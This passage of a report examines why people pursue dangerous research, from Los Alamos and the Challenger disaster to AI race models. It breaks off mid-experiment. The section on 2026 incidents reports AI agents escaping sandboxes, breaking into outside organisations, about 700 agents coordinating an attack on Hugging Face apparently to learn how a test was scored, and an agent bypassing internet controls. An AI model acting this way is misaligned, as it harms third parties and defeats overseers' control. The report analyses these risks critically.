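Oppenheimer spoke for scientists in general without citing anyone else. In a 1985 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos in December 1944, reported the reasons his colleagues had given him for staying.

Rotblat had realised in Warsaw in February 1939 that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion. He tried to forget the idea, and The Independent quotes him later comparing himself to a person ignoring the first symptoms of a fatal disease. But he worried that scientists in Germany would have fewer scruples. After Germany overran Poland that September, he decided that the Allies needed a bomb so they could threaten to retaliate if Hitler had one. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says this argument enabled him to still his conscience.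 He came to think it foolish, because he doubted that a threat would have deterred Hitler. He even called it a rationalisation, in a passage that Miller (2005) reposts in *leaving manhatten project*.

Rotblat reached Los Alamos in early 1944 and saw how much effort the bomb was taking, even with American resources. He concluded that Germany was unlikely to be close, but he stayed for most of the year in case the Germans had found a short cut. In March General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Rotblat was shocked but stayed. He told a writer for The New York Review of Books that he decided to leave when he heard that American investigators in Strasbourg had found evidence that Germany had no large bomb project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

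The introduction to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls him the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. His motives may have been more mixed. His biographer, Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, describes the circumstances of his departure as "far more complicated" than the moralistic account in Rotblat's (1985) essay, though no less noble. Rotblat notes at the start of the essay that he is leaving out personal elements. The head of security at Los Alamos, whose agents had suspected Rotblat of spying for the Soviets, forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat therefore agreed with James Chadwick, the physicist who led the British contingent, to say that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife. This was a cover story, but he had good reason to worry, since she was in Poland and he had not heard from her since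 1939. The German news may have decided him without being his only reason.

Rotblat wanted to know why other scientists had not made the same decision, since many of them had also joined mainly because of Germany. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the essay, he writes that the most frequent answer was "pure and simple scientific curiosity". These scientists wanted to see whether their calculations and predictions would come true, and felt that the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test in the New Mexico desert. Others thought the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and put off the debate until peace came. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand alone would harm their careers.

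Rotblat says curiosity was the most common reason for carrying on among the scientists with a social conscience, who were a minority. The majority, by his account, had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. He does not claim that curiosity kept most of Los Alamos at work. The scientists with qualms matter most here, because the others did not feel any conflict.

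He gave no numbers. He was banned from discussing his departure, so he could not ask others why they were staying, and he relied on earlier conversations and much later ones. By 1985 he had campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades, which might have made him remember the excuses of those who stayed more readily than their arguments. However, he reported a respectable reason (saving lives) alongside an embarrassing one (careers), and he admitted that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

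In the later interview Rotblat described his colleagues' curiosity slightly differently, saying they felt that, having gone so far, they would like to see whether the calculations came out, and then perhaps they would leave. "Having gone so far" suggests an unwillingness to abandon a nearly finished job, which isn't quite the same as wanting to know the answer. In 1945 one test would satisfy both wishes, so even the physicists might have had trouble telling them apart.

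Whichever it was, anyone who waited for the test result before joining the debate had almost no time left to influence it. The test took place in July 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later. Scientists in the project's Chicago laboratory had already been arguing about whether to use the bomb, but Oppenheimer testified that he heard very little talk of it at Los Alamos.

The end of the German threat is also the closest thing in this history to an experiment on rivalry as a motive. Many scientists had joined because of the race with Germany, which was over by May 1945 at the latest, when Germany surrendered. Yet according to Oppenheimer's testimony in Polenberg, they sped up, and he doubted that they had ever worked harder than between the surrender and the use of the bomb. Something other than fear of a German bomb must have kept them at work that summer.

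Curiosity does not account for everything the race leaves unexplained. The war with Japan was still going on, and Oppenheimer said that they wanted the bomb to be available if needed. Groves already had another rival in mind. Some scientists probably did not know in late 1944 what Rotblat knew, but that cannot explain why they continued after Germany surrendered. Galison and Bernstein write that the project had by then "taken on a larger momentum", and they mention that its tasks included exploring fundamental physics. Curiosity may therefore have contributed to the momentum, but their account does not show how much. The firmer lesson is that people who sincerely take up dangerous work to beat a particular opponent may well carry on after the opponent has dropped out, because by then they have other reasons.

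### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

For a short time in 1942, some of the same physicists considered a danger that would have killed them along with everybody else. Neither Oppenheimer's remark nor Rotblat's account concerns a danger of this kind. Teller's first rough equations for a hydrogen bomb indicated that it might ignite the light elements in the earth's crust. A related worry was that a nuclear explosion might start fusion in the nitrogen of the air. If fusing nitrogen released energy faster than the hot gas lost it, the reaction would spread until it had burned the atmosphere.

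By the time Oppenheimer hosted a conference in Berkeley that summer, more realistic calculations had suggested that a hydrogen bomb would not have such consequences, according to Galison and Bernstein. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the atmospheric case in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first explosions. They calculated that hot air at any temperature would lose more energy by radiation than it gained from fusion, so the reaction would die out. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were poor.

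A popular version of this story puts the odds of destroying the world at three in a million. The figure comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of an interview with the physicist Arthur Compton, who had run the Chicago laboratory. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been higher than about three in a million, and that the calculations came out slightly lower. The figure is secondhand and was published long after the event. Bethe, who had checked Teller's figures in 1942, rejected it and said that ignition was impossible.

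Bethe's objection makes sense given what the physicists were calculating. They compared the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose, which gives a margin of safety but no obvious way to get three in a million. A probability could only have come from someone's judgement of how likely the calculation was to be wrong. Compton may have made such a judgement, or Buck may have misunderstood him.

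If Buck reported him correctly, Compton set a strikingly low limit by today's standards. Many AI researchers put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10%, which is more than thirty thousand times higher. But the physicists of 1942 were in an easier position than AI developers. They had a specific mechanism to examine and equations that applied to it, and the answer was reassuring. None of them had to choose between a bomb they wanted to see work and a serious chance of igniting the atmosphere, so we cannot tell from the episode which they would have chosen. They do seem to have thought it necessary to settle the question, which is more than one would expect from Oppenheimer's maxim about arguing afterwards.

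### What AI developers have said

Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, made one of the clearest statements about curiosity as a motive for AI research. Khatchadourian (2015) overheard it at a Royal Society conference in London and reported it in *The Doomsday Invention*. Hinton, who then worked at Google, was talking to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had warned that AI could end humanity. Hinton said he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. With an awkward smile, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

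Hinton's remark is better evidence than Oppenheimer's. Hinton was talking about himself, in the present tense, with no board to convince, and his answer was unflattering. He also set aside "the usual arguments" as not the real reason, which people seldom do when they are defending themselves. But the word "sweet" echoes Oppenheimer, as Khatchadourian points out, and Hinton may have used a famous phrase to get out of an awkward question gracefully.

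Hinton also had a different danger in mind from the one Evan Hubinger and others describe now. He was worried about governments misusing AI, and he did not expect human-level systems before 2070. When asked afterwards whether people could control an AI, he said that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. So he had noticed the problem of control but thought it was decades away. Someone who would pursue a discovery despite a danger to strangers in fifty years might not do so if the same danger were expected within ten.

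Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. By then he thought superhuman AI might be much closer than he had expected. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Calling this replaceability argument an excuse showed how little weight he gave it. The newspaper reported that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line when people asked how he could work on something so dangerous, but that he no longer did. He was 75 and had already made his discoveries, so his example is weaker evidence of what a younger researcher would give up.

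Elon Musk, who warned of the dangers of AI for years before founding the AI company xAI, has described a somewhat different attraction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known critics of AI development, quote two of his remarks from 2025 in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, but without the surrounding conversations. In one, Musk said he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to make *Terminator* real, but then realised that it was happening with or without him. He said one could be a spectator or a participant, and "I'd rather be a participant". In the other, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be. Even then, he said, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

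A wish to see AI arrive, whatever the consequences, is no reason to build it, because a spectator would see it too. So even if people take Musk's second remark as pure curiosity, that curiosity doesn't explain why he would build AI himself. If his first remark is accurate and AI was going to arrive anyway, he would have seen it regardless, and building it gave him only a part in the event and perhaps some influence over it. Hinton's phrase is ambiguous in the same way. "The prospect of discovery" could mean the prospect of knowing how intelligence works or of being the one who finds out. Only the first is curiosity in the sense of the laboratory experiments, where nobody stood to become famous for learning how a card trick was done.

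Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Musk's reasoning explains some of the industry's behaviour but doubt that it explains most of it. They say they spoke to many of the people who now run the leading AI companies before those companies existed, and most of the explanations they favour do not involve curiosity. They suspect that many executives do not feel the truth of what they say about extinction. They also describe scientists who fall in love with a beautiful idea that is hard to test and then overestimate its chances. In AI, the inventor of an elegant plan for making superintelligence safe could underestimate the danger in the same way. Curiosity had no such effect on how volunteers estimated the odds when they risked a shock to learn a magician's secret, but they could read the odds off a wheel, and no AI developer can do that. Yudkowsky and Soares present their account as guesswork, and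 they are not neutral observers, since they want the companies to stop.

### A few famous men

This testimony all comes from a handful of well-known men, and their remarks have lasted partly because they are quotable. The physicists who refused to work on the hydrogen bomb had less occasion to explain themselves, as did Rotblat's untroubled majority. Someone who read only the famous remarks would conclude that curiosity is everywhere in dangerous research, and could not tell if that were wrong.

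Curiosity is also a fairly comfortable motive to admit. Scientists admire it in one another, whereas a physicist who said he stayed at Los Alamos for his career would have looked shabby, so some people may have said curiosity when they meant ambition. Employees of AI companies today might instead understate their curiosity. Those who have told the public that their work could kill everyone will probably want to give a weightier reason than that the problems are fascinating, even if that is what motivates them.

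Better evidence would have to come from large numbers of ordinary staff, responding anonymously, and would have to distinguish the motives that a single word like "sweet" can cover. One way would be to ask researchers whether they would leave if they knew that another team, just as careful as theirs, would finish the same project on the same date and send them a full account of the results. Someone who mainly wants to know the answer would lose very little by leaving, so anyone who would still refuse must want something else, such as the credit, the salary, the company of colleagues or control over the work. AIWI's questionnaire for AI company staff would be a natural place to ask this.

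## How a known danger loses its weight

Curiosity can draw people towards dangerous work, and the danger may also stop deterring them. A person may be able to describe a danger, and perhaps put a number on it, without feeling it. In an organisation, each breach of a safety standard that ends without harm can make the next breach easier to accept. Either process can happen without the other. An engineer may lie awake over a risk that their employer has formally accepted, and a newcomer may feel nothing about a danger on their first day, before it has become routine.

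### Liking a technology and thinking it safe

People who like a technology tend to think it both more useful and less dangerous than people who dislike it. Psychologists explain this with the affect heuristic, a mental short cut in which people consult their overall feeling about something instead of weighing its good and bad points. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested this in two experiments, reported in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. They began with a puzzling survey finding that the more benefit people see in a hazard, the less risk they see in it. In the real world, risk and benefit should if anything rise together, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless.

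In the first experiment, 54 psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, cigarettes and nuclear power plants. Twenty-eight of them had about five seconds per rating, and the other 26 took as long as they liked. If feeling is faster than analysis, the hurried students should have relied more on feeling. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two ratings across students. It averaged −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. Hurried students who saw more benefit in alcohol tended to see much less risk in it (−0.71), while the others' two ratings were almost unrelated (0.07).

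A second analysis of the same data gave a weaker result. When the researchers correlated each student's own ratings across items, the averages were −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In both analyses, the effect was smaller when people had time to think, as AI developers do.

The second experiment deliberately changed people's feelings. Students at the University of Oregon (the paper gives both 213 and 219 as their number) rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They then read a short text about each that described either its risk or its benefit as high or low, and rated it again. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10, and their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although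 the text had not mentioned benefits.

The results varied a lot around these averages. Only half of the texts shifted the target rating in the intended direction. When they did, the other rating moved as the theory predicts 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved the opposite way 23%.

The main result has held up fairly well. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read that a technology was very risky lowered their rating of its benefit by about one point out of ten, and those who read that it was safe raised it by about three quarters of a point. Reading that it was very beneficial lowered their rating of its risk by 0.62 points. But reading that it had little benefit did not make it seem riskier, as the affect heuristic predicts it should. If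 the same holds in an AI company, talk of curing diseases could make the work seem a little safer to the staff, but a colleague who debunked that talk would not make the work seem more dangerous again.

Neither team showed that feelings cause the effect. Someone who learns that a technology is very useful might reason that regulators must have made it safe, or might answer a question about risk by judging whether the technology is good on balance. Efendic and colleagues accept that these explanations remain plausible.

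The affect heuristic could help explain why some enthusiastic developers think AI is safe. It is less helpful in explaining the developers this report is mainly about, who like their work and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. Perhaps their estimates would be even higher if they disliked AI. But if the danger has come to matter less to them, their estimates have not fallen very much as a result.

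### Stating a danger without feeling it

*Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes between risk as feelings, a fast, instinctive reaction to danger, and risk as analysis, which uses logic and evidence. The two can conflict, as when a nervous flyer knows the accident statistics and is frightened anyway. A developer who calculates a high chance of extinction and then has an ordinary day at work would be the reverse case.

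The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015 and has pestered his friends about the risks of AI ever since. In *Why would anyone build it?* (2026), he says he finds it plausible in theory that a superintelligence will kill everyone, yet the idea "has not affected my life choices in any meaningful way". He lists this inability to absorb a danger among the reasons why people build things that could destroy civilisation.

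Tallarita does not build AI, though, and someone who can do little about a danger has a good reason to carry on as before, however strongly they feel about it. An engineer at a frontier AI company can at least leave. It is also unclear what other behaviour would show that a person feels the danger. Someone who feels it might still save for retirement, because a person with a 90% chance of surviving the decade ought to save.

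Tallarita's historical example is Frederick Soddy, an English chemist who worked with Ernest Rutherford on radioactivity and helped to show that atoms contain an enormous store of energy. In a 1904 lecture Soddy said that anyone who could control its release "would possess a weapon by which he could destroy the earth if he chose". But he thought this unlikely. According to Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Soddy took the fact that no such release had ever happened as the best possible assurance that it never would. This is a poor argument, because the earth's survival up to 1904 was some evidence that atoms do not explode on their own, but no evidence of what a chemist might one day make them do.

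For the next ten years Soddy promoted atomic energy. He said in 1906 that a ton of uranium a year could supply more energy than all of London's power stations, and he described the prize as "in full view". In 1912 he argued that controlling this energy was the only known escape from an eventual shortage of fuel. Trenn (1979), in *The Central Role of Energy in Soddy's Holistic and Critical Approach*, writes that Soddy did not foresee at that time that people might misuse the achievement for destruction. Yet Soddy had raised this danger in his own lecture eight years earlier, though it seems to have played no part in his plans.

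The First World War changed this. In 1915 Soddy asked people to imagine the war being fought with an atomic explosive, and warned that scientists might discover one in time for the next generation to use. He came to hope that nobody would learn to control atomic energy until society was mature enough to be trusted with it. After 1919, when physicists reported the first artificial transmutation of an element, he largely gave up research in the field and campaigned for monetary reform, because he blamed the money system for turning scientific discoveries to destructive ends. According to Trenn, scientists came to see him as a traitor, and economists came to see him as an upstart.

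The war may have made Soddy feel a danger he had previously only known about, but it also gave him new information. He had watched governments take a chemical process that promised to feed people and use it to make armaments, and he could infer that they would treat atomic energy the same way. His case shows that someone can describe a catastrophe publicly a decade before it affects what they do, but it doesn't show that the delay came from a lack of feeling.

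A calm manner is even weaker evidence that someone no longer feels the danger. In 1960 the American strategist Herman Kahn calculated that a nuclear war might kill 160 million Americans, and told readers that most survivors could go on to lead normal and happy lives. The Common Dreams opinion article *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* calls AI developers the Herman Kahns of our time. But Kahn wrote calmly on purpose, because he thought governments could not plan for a nuclear war they were too horrified to discuss. An AI researcher who calmly gives a probability of extinction may have a similar reason.

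### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

An organisation can come to accept a danger even if everyone in it takes that danger seriously. The best-known study of this concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had known for years that these seals did not work as designed.

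Both the press and the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident concluded that managers under schedule and budget pressure had knowingly overruled their engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the documents for about a decade and rejected that account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the launch was a disastrous mistake by people who were mostly following their organisation's rules. She called the process behind it the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a breach of a safety standard because nothing bad has followed.

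Vaughan found that NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, repeated the same five steps:

1. They found a sign of possible danger, such as a scorched seal in a booster recovered after a flight.
2. They officially acknowledged it as a problem.
3. They reviewed the evidence.
4. They officially accepted the remaining risk.
5. They launched the next shuttle.

At the third step, the engineers compared the new damage with what they had accepted the last time, rather than with the original design, which allowed for no damage to the seals. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten into a seal. Tests suggested that a seal could lose more material than that and still hold, so they treated the difference as a safety margin. By 1985 gas had got past a primary seal and damaged the backup behind it. NASA then placed a formal constraint on further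 launches but waived it for every flight that followed, according to the presidential commission's report.

No single step was reckless. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the engineers kept trying to fix the joint, for example with a heat-resistant putty, and that the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

But the shuttle's safe returns were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger's last launch was the programme's 25th. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row would have been (24/25)²⁴, or about 38%, so a very dangerous shuttle could easily have had the same record. Feynman, who sat on the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The damaged seals were better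 evidence, because they showed that the joint was not working as designed.

On the evening before the launch, the forecast overnight low was 22°F (about −5.5°C). Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* describes the telephone conference that followed, with 34 people at three sites. Thiokol's engineers worried that cold would stiffen the rubber, and the company recommended not launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest flight so far. NASA managers objected that the data did not support the recommendation. Thiokol's managers went off the line to confer and withdrew it.

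Geraghty, in *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*, notes that the engineers' warning softened from "a no-go below 53°F" to a statement that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness". He attributes this to a strong faith at NASA in the backup seal. The engineers also had to show that the launch was dangerous, when normally they would have had to show that it was safe.

### Objections to Vaughan's account

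Some engineers never came to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol wrote to a senior manager that failing to deal with the joint could lead to a catastrophe and the loss of human life. He argued against the launch the evening before it and lost. His sympathisers see this as managers overruling an engineer who knew better, but Thiokol's engineers had presented the seals as an acceptable risk in reviews before earlier flights. The two accounts may apply to different periods. Normalisation explains well how a damaged seal became acceptable between 1981 and 1985, but pressure from managers seems to better explain what happened in the last few hours.

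Before 1996, most social scientists who wrote about the launch blamed groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the tendency of close-knit groups to put harmony before scrutiny. The magazine Astronomy points out that this partly fits, because the engineers who objected came from an outside firm and NASA was overconfident, having never lost anyone in flight. But groupthink mainly describes what goes wrong in a meeting, and the shuttle had been flying with damaged seals for years before the meeting about this launch.

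The decisive error may also have been a simple failure of analysis. On the telephone, the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA. Yet the commission later showed that comparing all the earlier flights, including those with no damage, would have made the effect of cold clear, because seals had been damaged on all the coldest launches and on few of the warm ones. Nobody had made that comparison. This partly supports Vaughan, who also blamed knowledge scattered among separate groups. But an organisation whose standards had never slipped could make the same mistake.

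A more general difficulty is hindsight. Every organisation that runs a complicated machine accepts some faults, and most turn out to be harmless. Researchers who study only the faults that came before a disaster will find a history of acceptance every time. In 2003 investigators found that NASA had come to accept foam striking the shuttle in much the same way before it lost a second shuttle, Columbia. The pattern can therefore recur even in an organisation that has reason to know about it, but people investigated this case, too, because it ended badly. To show how often accepting a fault leads to disaster, researchers would also have to count the accepted faults that didn't.

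### Weapons tests that worked

Confidence can also grow when nothing goes wrong. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson described life at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, whose scientists designed nuclear weapons and tested them underground. He argued that the tests served as rituals as well as experiments. Designers spent a long time preparing a device, worried about whether it would work, and gained standing among their colleagues when it did. Each success strengthened their sense that they had mastered the weapons. Gusterson thought this also made them more confident that people could keep nuclear weapons under control.

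The second belief does not follow from the first, because a successful test shows that a bomb explodes as designed but gives little evidence about whether a government will ever use it. The scientists also argued that nuclear weapons prevented war by making it too terrible to start. People who already believed this were more likely to take a job at Livermore, so the scientists' confidence may not have come entirely from the tests.

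AI developers could draw a similar inference from their product launches. Each model they release without a catastrophe shows that people can survive a model of that capability. But a run of safe releases is poor evidence about superintelligence, which would be far more capable.

### Programmers and their AI agents

The closest everyday counterpart to the damage NASA accepted is the way programmers use AI agents, which are AI systems that can run commands and change files on a computer. An agent may delete something important by mistake, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document it reads. Coding agents therefore commonly ask for permission before they act, but users can turn these requests off. One option for doing so in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the word "dangerously" in its name, so users who choose it have been warned.

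Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of their sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. This difference is consistent with normalisation of deviance, with users relaxing their guard after each session that ends well.

However, the same study found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Some had apparently stopped approving every action in advance and instead watched for trouble, which may be a sensible way to supervise a fast agent. They may also have learned which tasks are safe to hand over. People who dislike the tool probably give up long before their 750th session, so the experienced users may have been more trusting from the start. Broad access becomes more common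 with experience, but these figures don't show how much of the change is due to carelessness.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), security researcher Johann Rehberger borrowed Vaughan's term and argued that companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these attacks, predicted in January 2026 that coding agents would have their own Challenger disaster. He said he also runs agents with far too much access, and that each time his computer comes to no harm, he feels that it was fine. Willison knows the danger as well as almost anyone, so he isn't doing this out of ignorance. He also benefits from taking the risk, since an agent that keeps stopping to ask for permission is much less useful.

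### The incidents of 2026

AI companies test their agents' hacking ability on practice targets inside a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no way out. Garton Ash (2026) notes in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* that by late August 2026 agents made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all got out of sandboxes and broken into outside systems. If normalisation of deviance is at work inside AI companies, it should show in their responses to these successive incidents.

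Anthropic's models got into the systems of three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. Anthropic announced this on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest breaches it has disclosed date back to April. If nobody at the company noticed them before the summer, they cannot have served as a warning.

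Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

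From 20 July, people at OpenAI knew that their agents could leave a test and attack a real company. By 30 July, people at Anthropic knew the same about theirs. After a two-week pause in some of its training, OpenAI went ahead with its largest run on 28 August, and on 3 September began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. On 9 September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

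On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs bypassed a control on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other work with its most capable models. The incident was much smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, but it came two months after OpenAI learned that its agents could get past the barriers around them, and just over three weeks after the largest run went ahead.

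### Unnoticed faults or accepted risks

The companies could reply that these were configuration errors they had not noticed. This is a good answer for the first incidents. Anthropic's tests were set up wrongly, and staff who believe a sandbox is sealed are not knowingly accepting the risk of a leak. NASA's engineers, by contrast, had handled the damaged seals.

The reply works less well for what came later. After July, OpenAI's staff may not have known about the particular gap that an agent found in September, but they knew that sandboxes could have gaps and that their agents would go through them. The general danger was known even if each specific fault came as a surprise, and each new fault makes it harder to claim that nobody expected more.

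Accepting a known risk is different from letting standards slip, and the evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI's standards slipped. Vaughan's process depends on breaches that seem harmless, but the attack on Hugging Face hurt another company and made headlines. We would also expect OpenAI's reactions to weaken if it were getting used to such incidents, yet its September pause covered more of its work than its August pause, even though it followed a less serious incident. On the other hand, OpenAI resumed its largest training run within six weeks of tracing the July attack to its own agents, and another agent then got out. OpenAI did add safeguards before resuming, but this doesn't prove that its standards held, because NASA also repaired the joint before flying again.

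A comparison with a standard from before the trouble started would settle the question. Suppose that in early 2026 OpenAI's staff had written down how sure they needed to be that a sandbox was sealed before training a more capable model inside it. If the company applied that standard on 28 August, it made a judgement that turned out to be too optimistic. If it asked only whether its sandboxes were better than they had been in July, it was doing what NASA did with the seals.

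## Competition and the fear of falling behind

A company may relax a safety standard even if nobody there has grown used to the danger. When a rival is about to overtake it, a month's delay for precautions does it more harm than before, and people who are frightened by their own work may still skip the precautions. The experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated competition among the worst problems in AI, with an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, the same as dangerous capabilities of AI systems. They estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical countermeasures, that estimate fell to 10% or less, while the one for dangerous capabilities stayed above 10%, so they seem to have thought competition was easier to reduce. The Anh Han and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh,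 two specialists in AI races, co-wrote the study with many others.

### A model of the race

The standard model of how competition erodes safety comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They imagine several teams racing to build the first AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
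- *µ* (the Greek letter mu) is the highest possible capability. When it is large, skill mostly decides the race. When it is small, a team gains more by taking risks.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it.

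Suppose one team has a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9, so it scores 0.6. Another has a capability of 1.2 but cuts its safety level to 0.4, so it scores 0.8. The less capable team wins, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

Nobody in this model wants a disaster or misjudges how likely one is. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

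If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it on average, while letting a rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The cut therefore gains the team *ε* × *se*/*µ*. But in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, the team has now added *ε* to the chance of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. At the equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives:

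*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If *µ* is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

A team's precautions also depend on what it knows about its rivals. A team that knows only its own capability chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take fewer precautions. When every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest always wins. It chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, again up to 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team, so it takes almost no precautions when the race is very close.

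Setting *µ* to 2 in the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity never lowers the risk, and neither does going from knowing no team's capability to knowing one's own or everyone's. The other effects have exceptions. If skill counts for little and enmity is low, teams are safer knowing all the capabilities than only their own. For two teams with *µ* and *e* both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when they know both capabilities and 78% when each knows only its own.

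Extra teams usually raise the chance of disaster, but they can lower it when capability counts for a lot and each team knows only its own. With *µ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised to find that knowing more about rivals' progress could make a race more dangerous. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Frontier AI companies today can test each other's released models within hours, although they keep unreleased ones secret. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, seeing how close their rivals are has made these companies' race more dangerous.

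In practice, teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting its safety precautions a little in response to the others' last cut. From outside, this would resemble the way standards slipped at NASA before the Challenger accident, except that every team would be lowering its standards knowingly.

In the model, any team can have complete safety if it is willing to go slower. That is a generous assumption, since Evan Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe at any speed, ending the rivalry would help only if the companies used the extra time to find out how, or did not build it.

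It also gives no team a reason to think itself more careful than the others, so it leaves out the fear of less responsible competitors that Jacob Coxon and Samuel Marks both described. That fear would have much the same effect as enmity, because a team that wishes its rival well but expects the rival's AI to fail has a reason to finish first, even if that means skipping some precautions.

### An experiment with a race

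Armstrong and colleagues worked out what perfectly rational teams would do. Fernández Domingos and Han studied human behaviour in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and asked each to play a company in a technology race.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid better within the round:

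- Two Safe players earned 1 point each.
- Two Unsafe players earned 2 points each.
- If the players chose differently, the Unsafe one earned 2.4 points and the Safe one 0.6.

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 points each.

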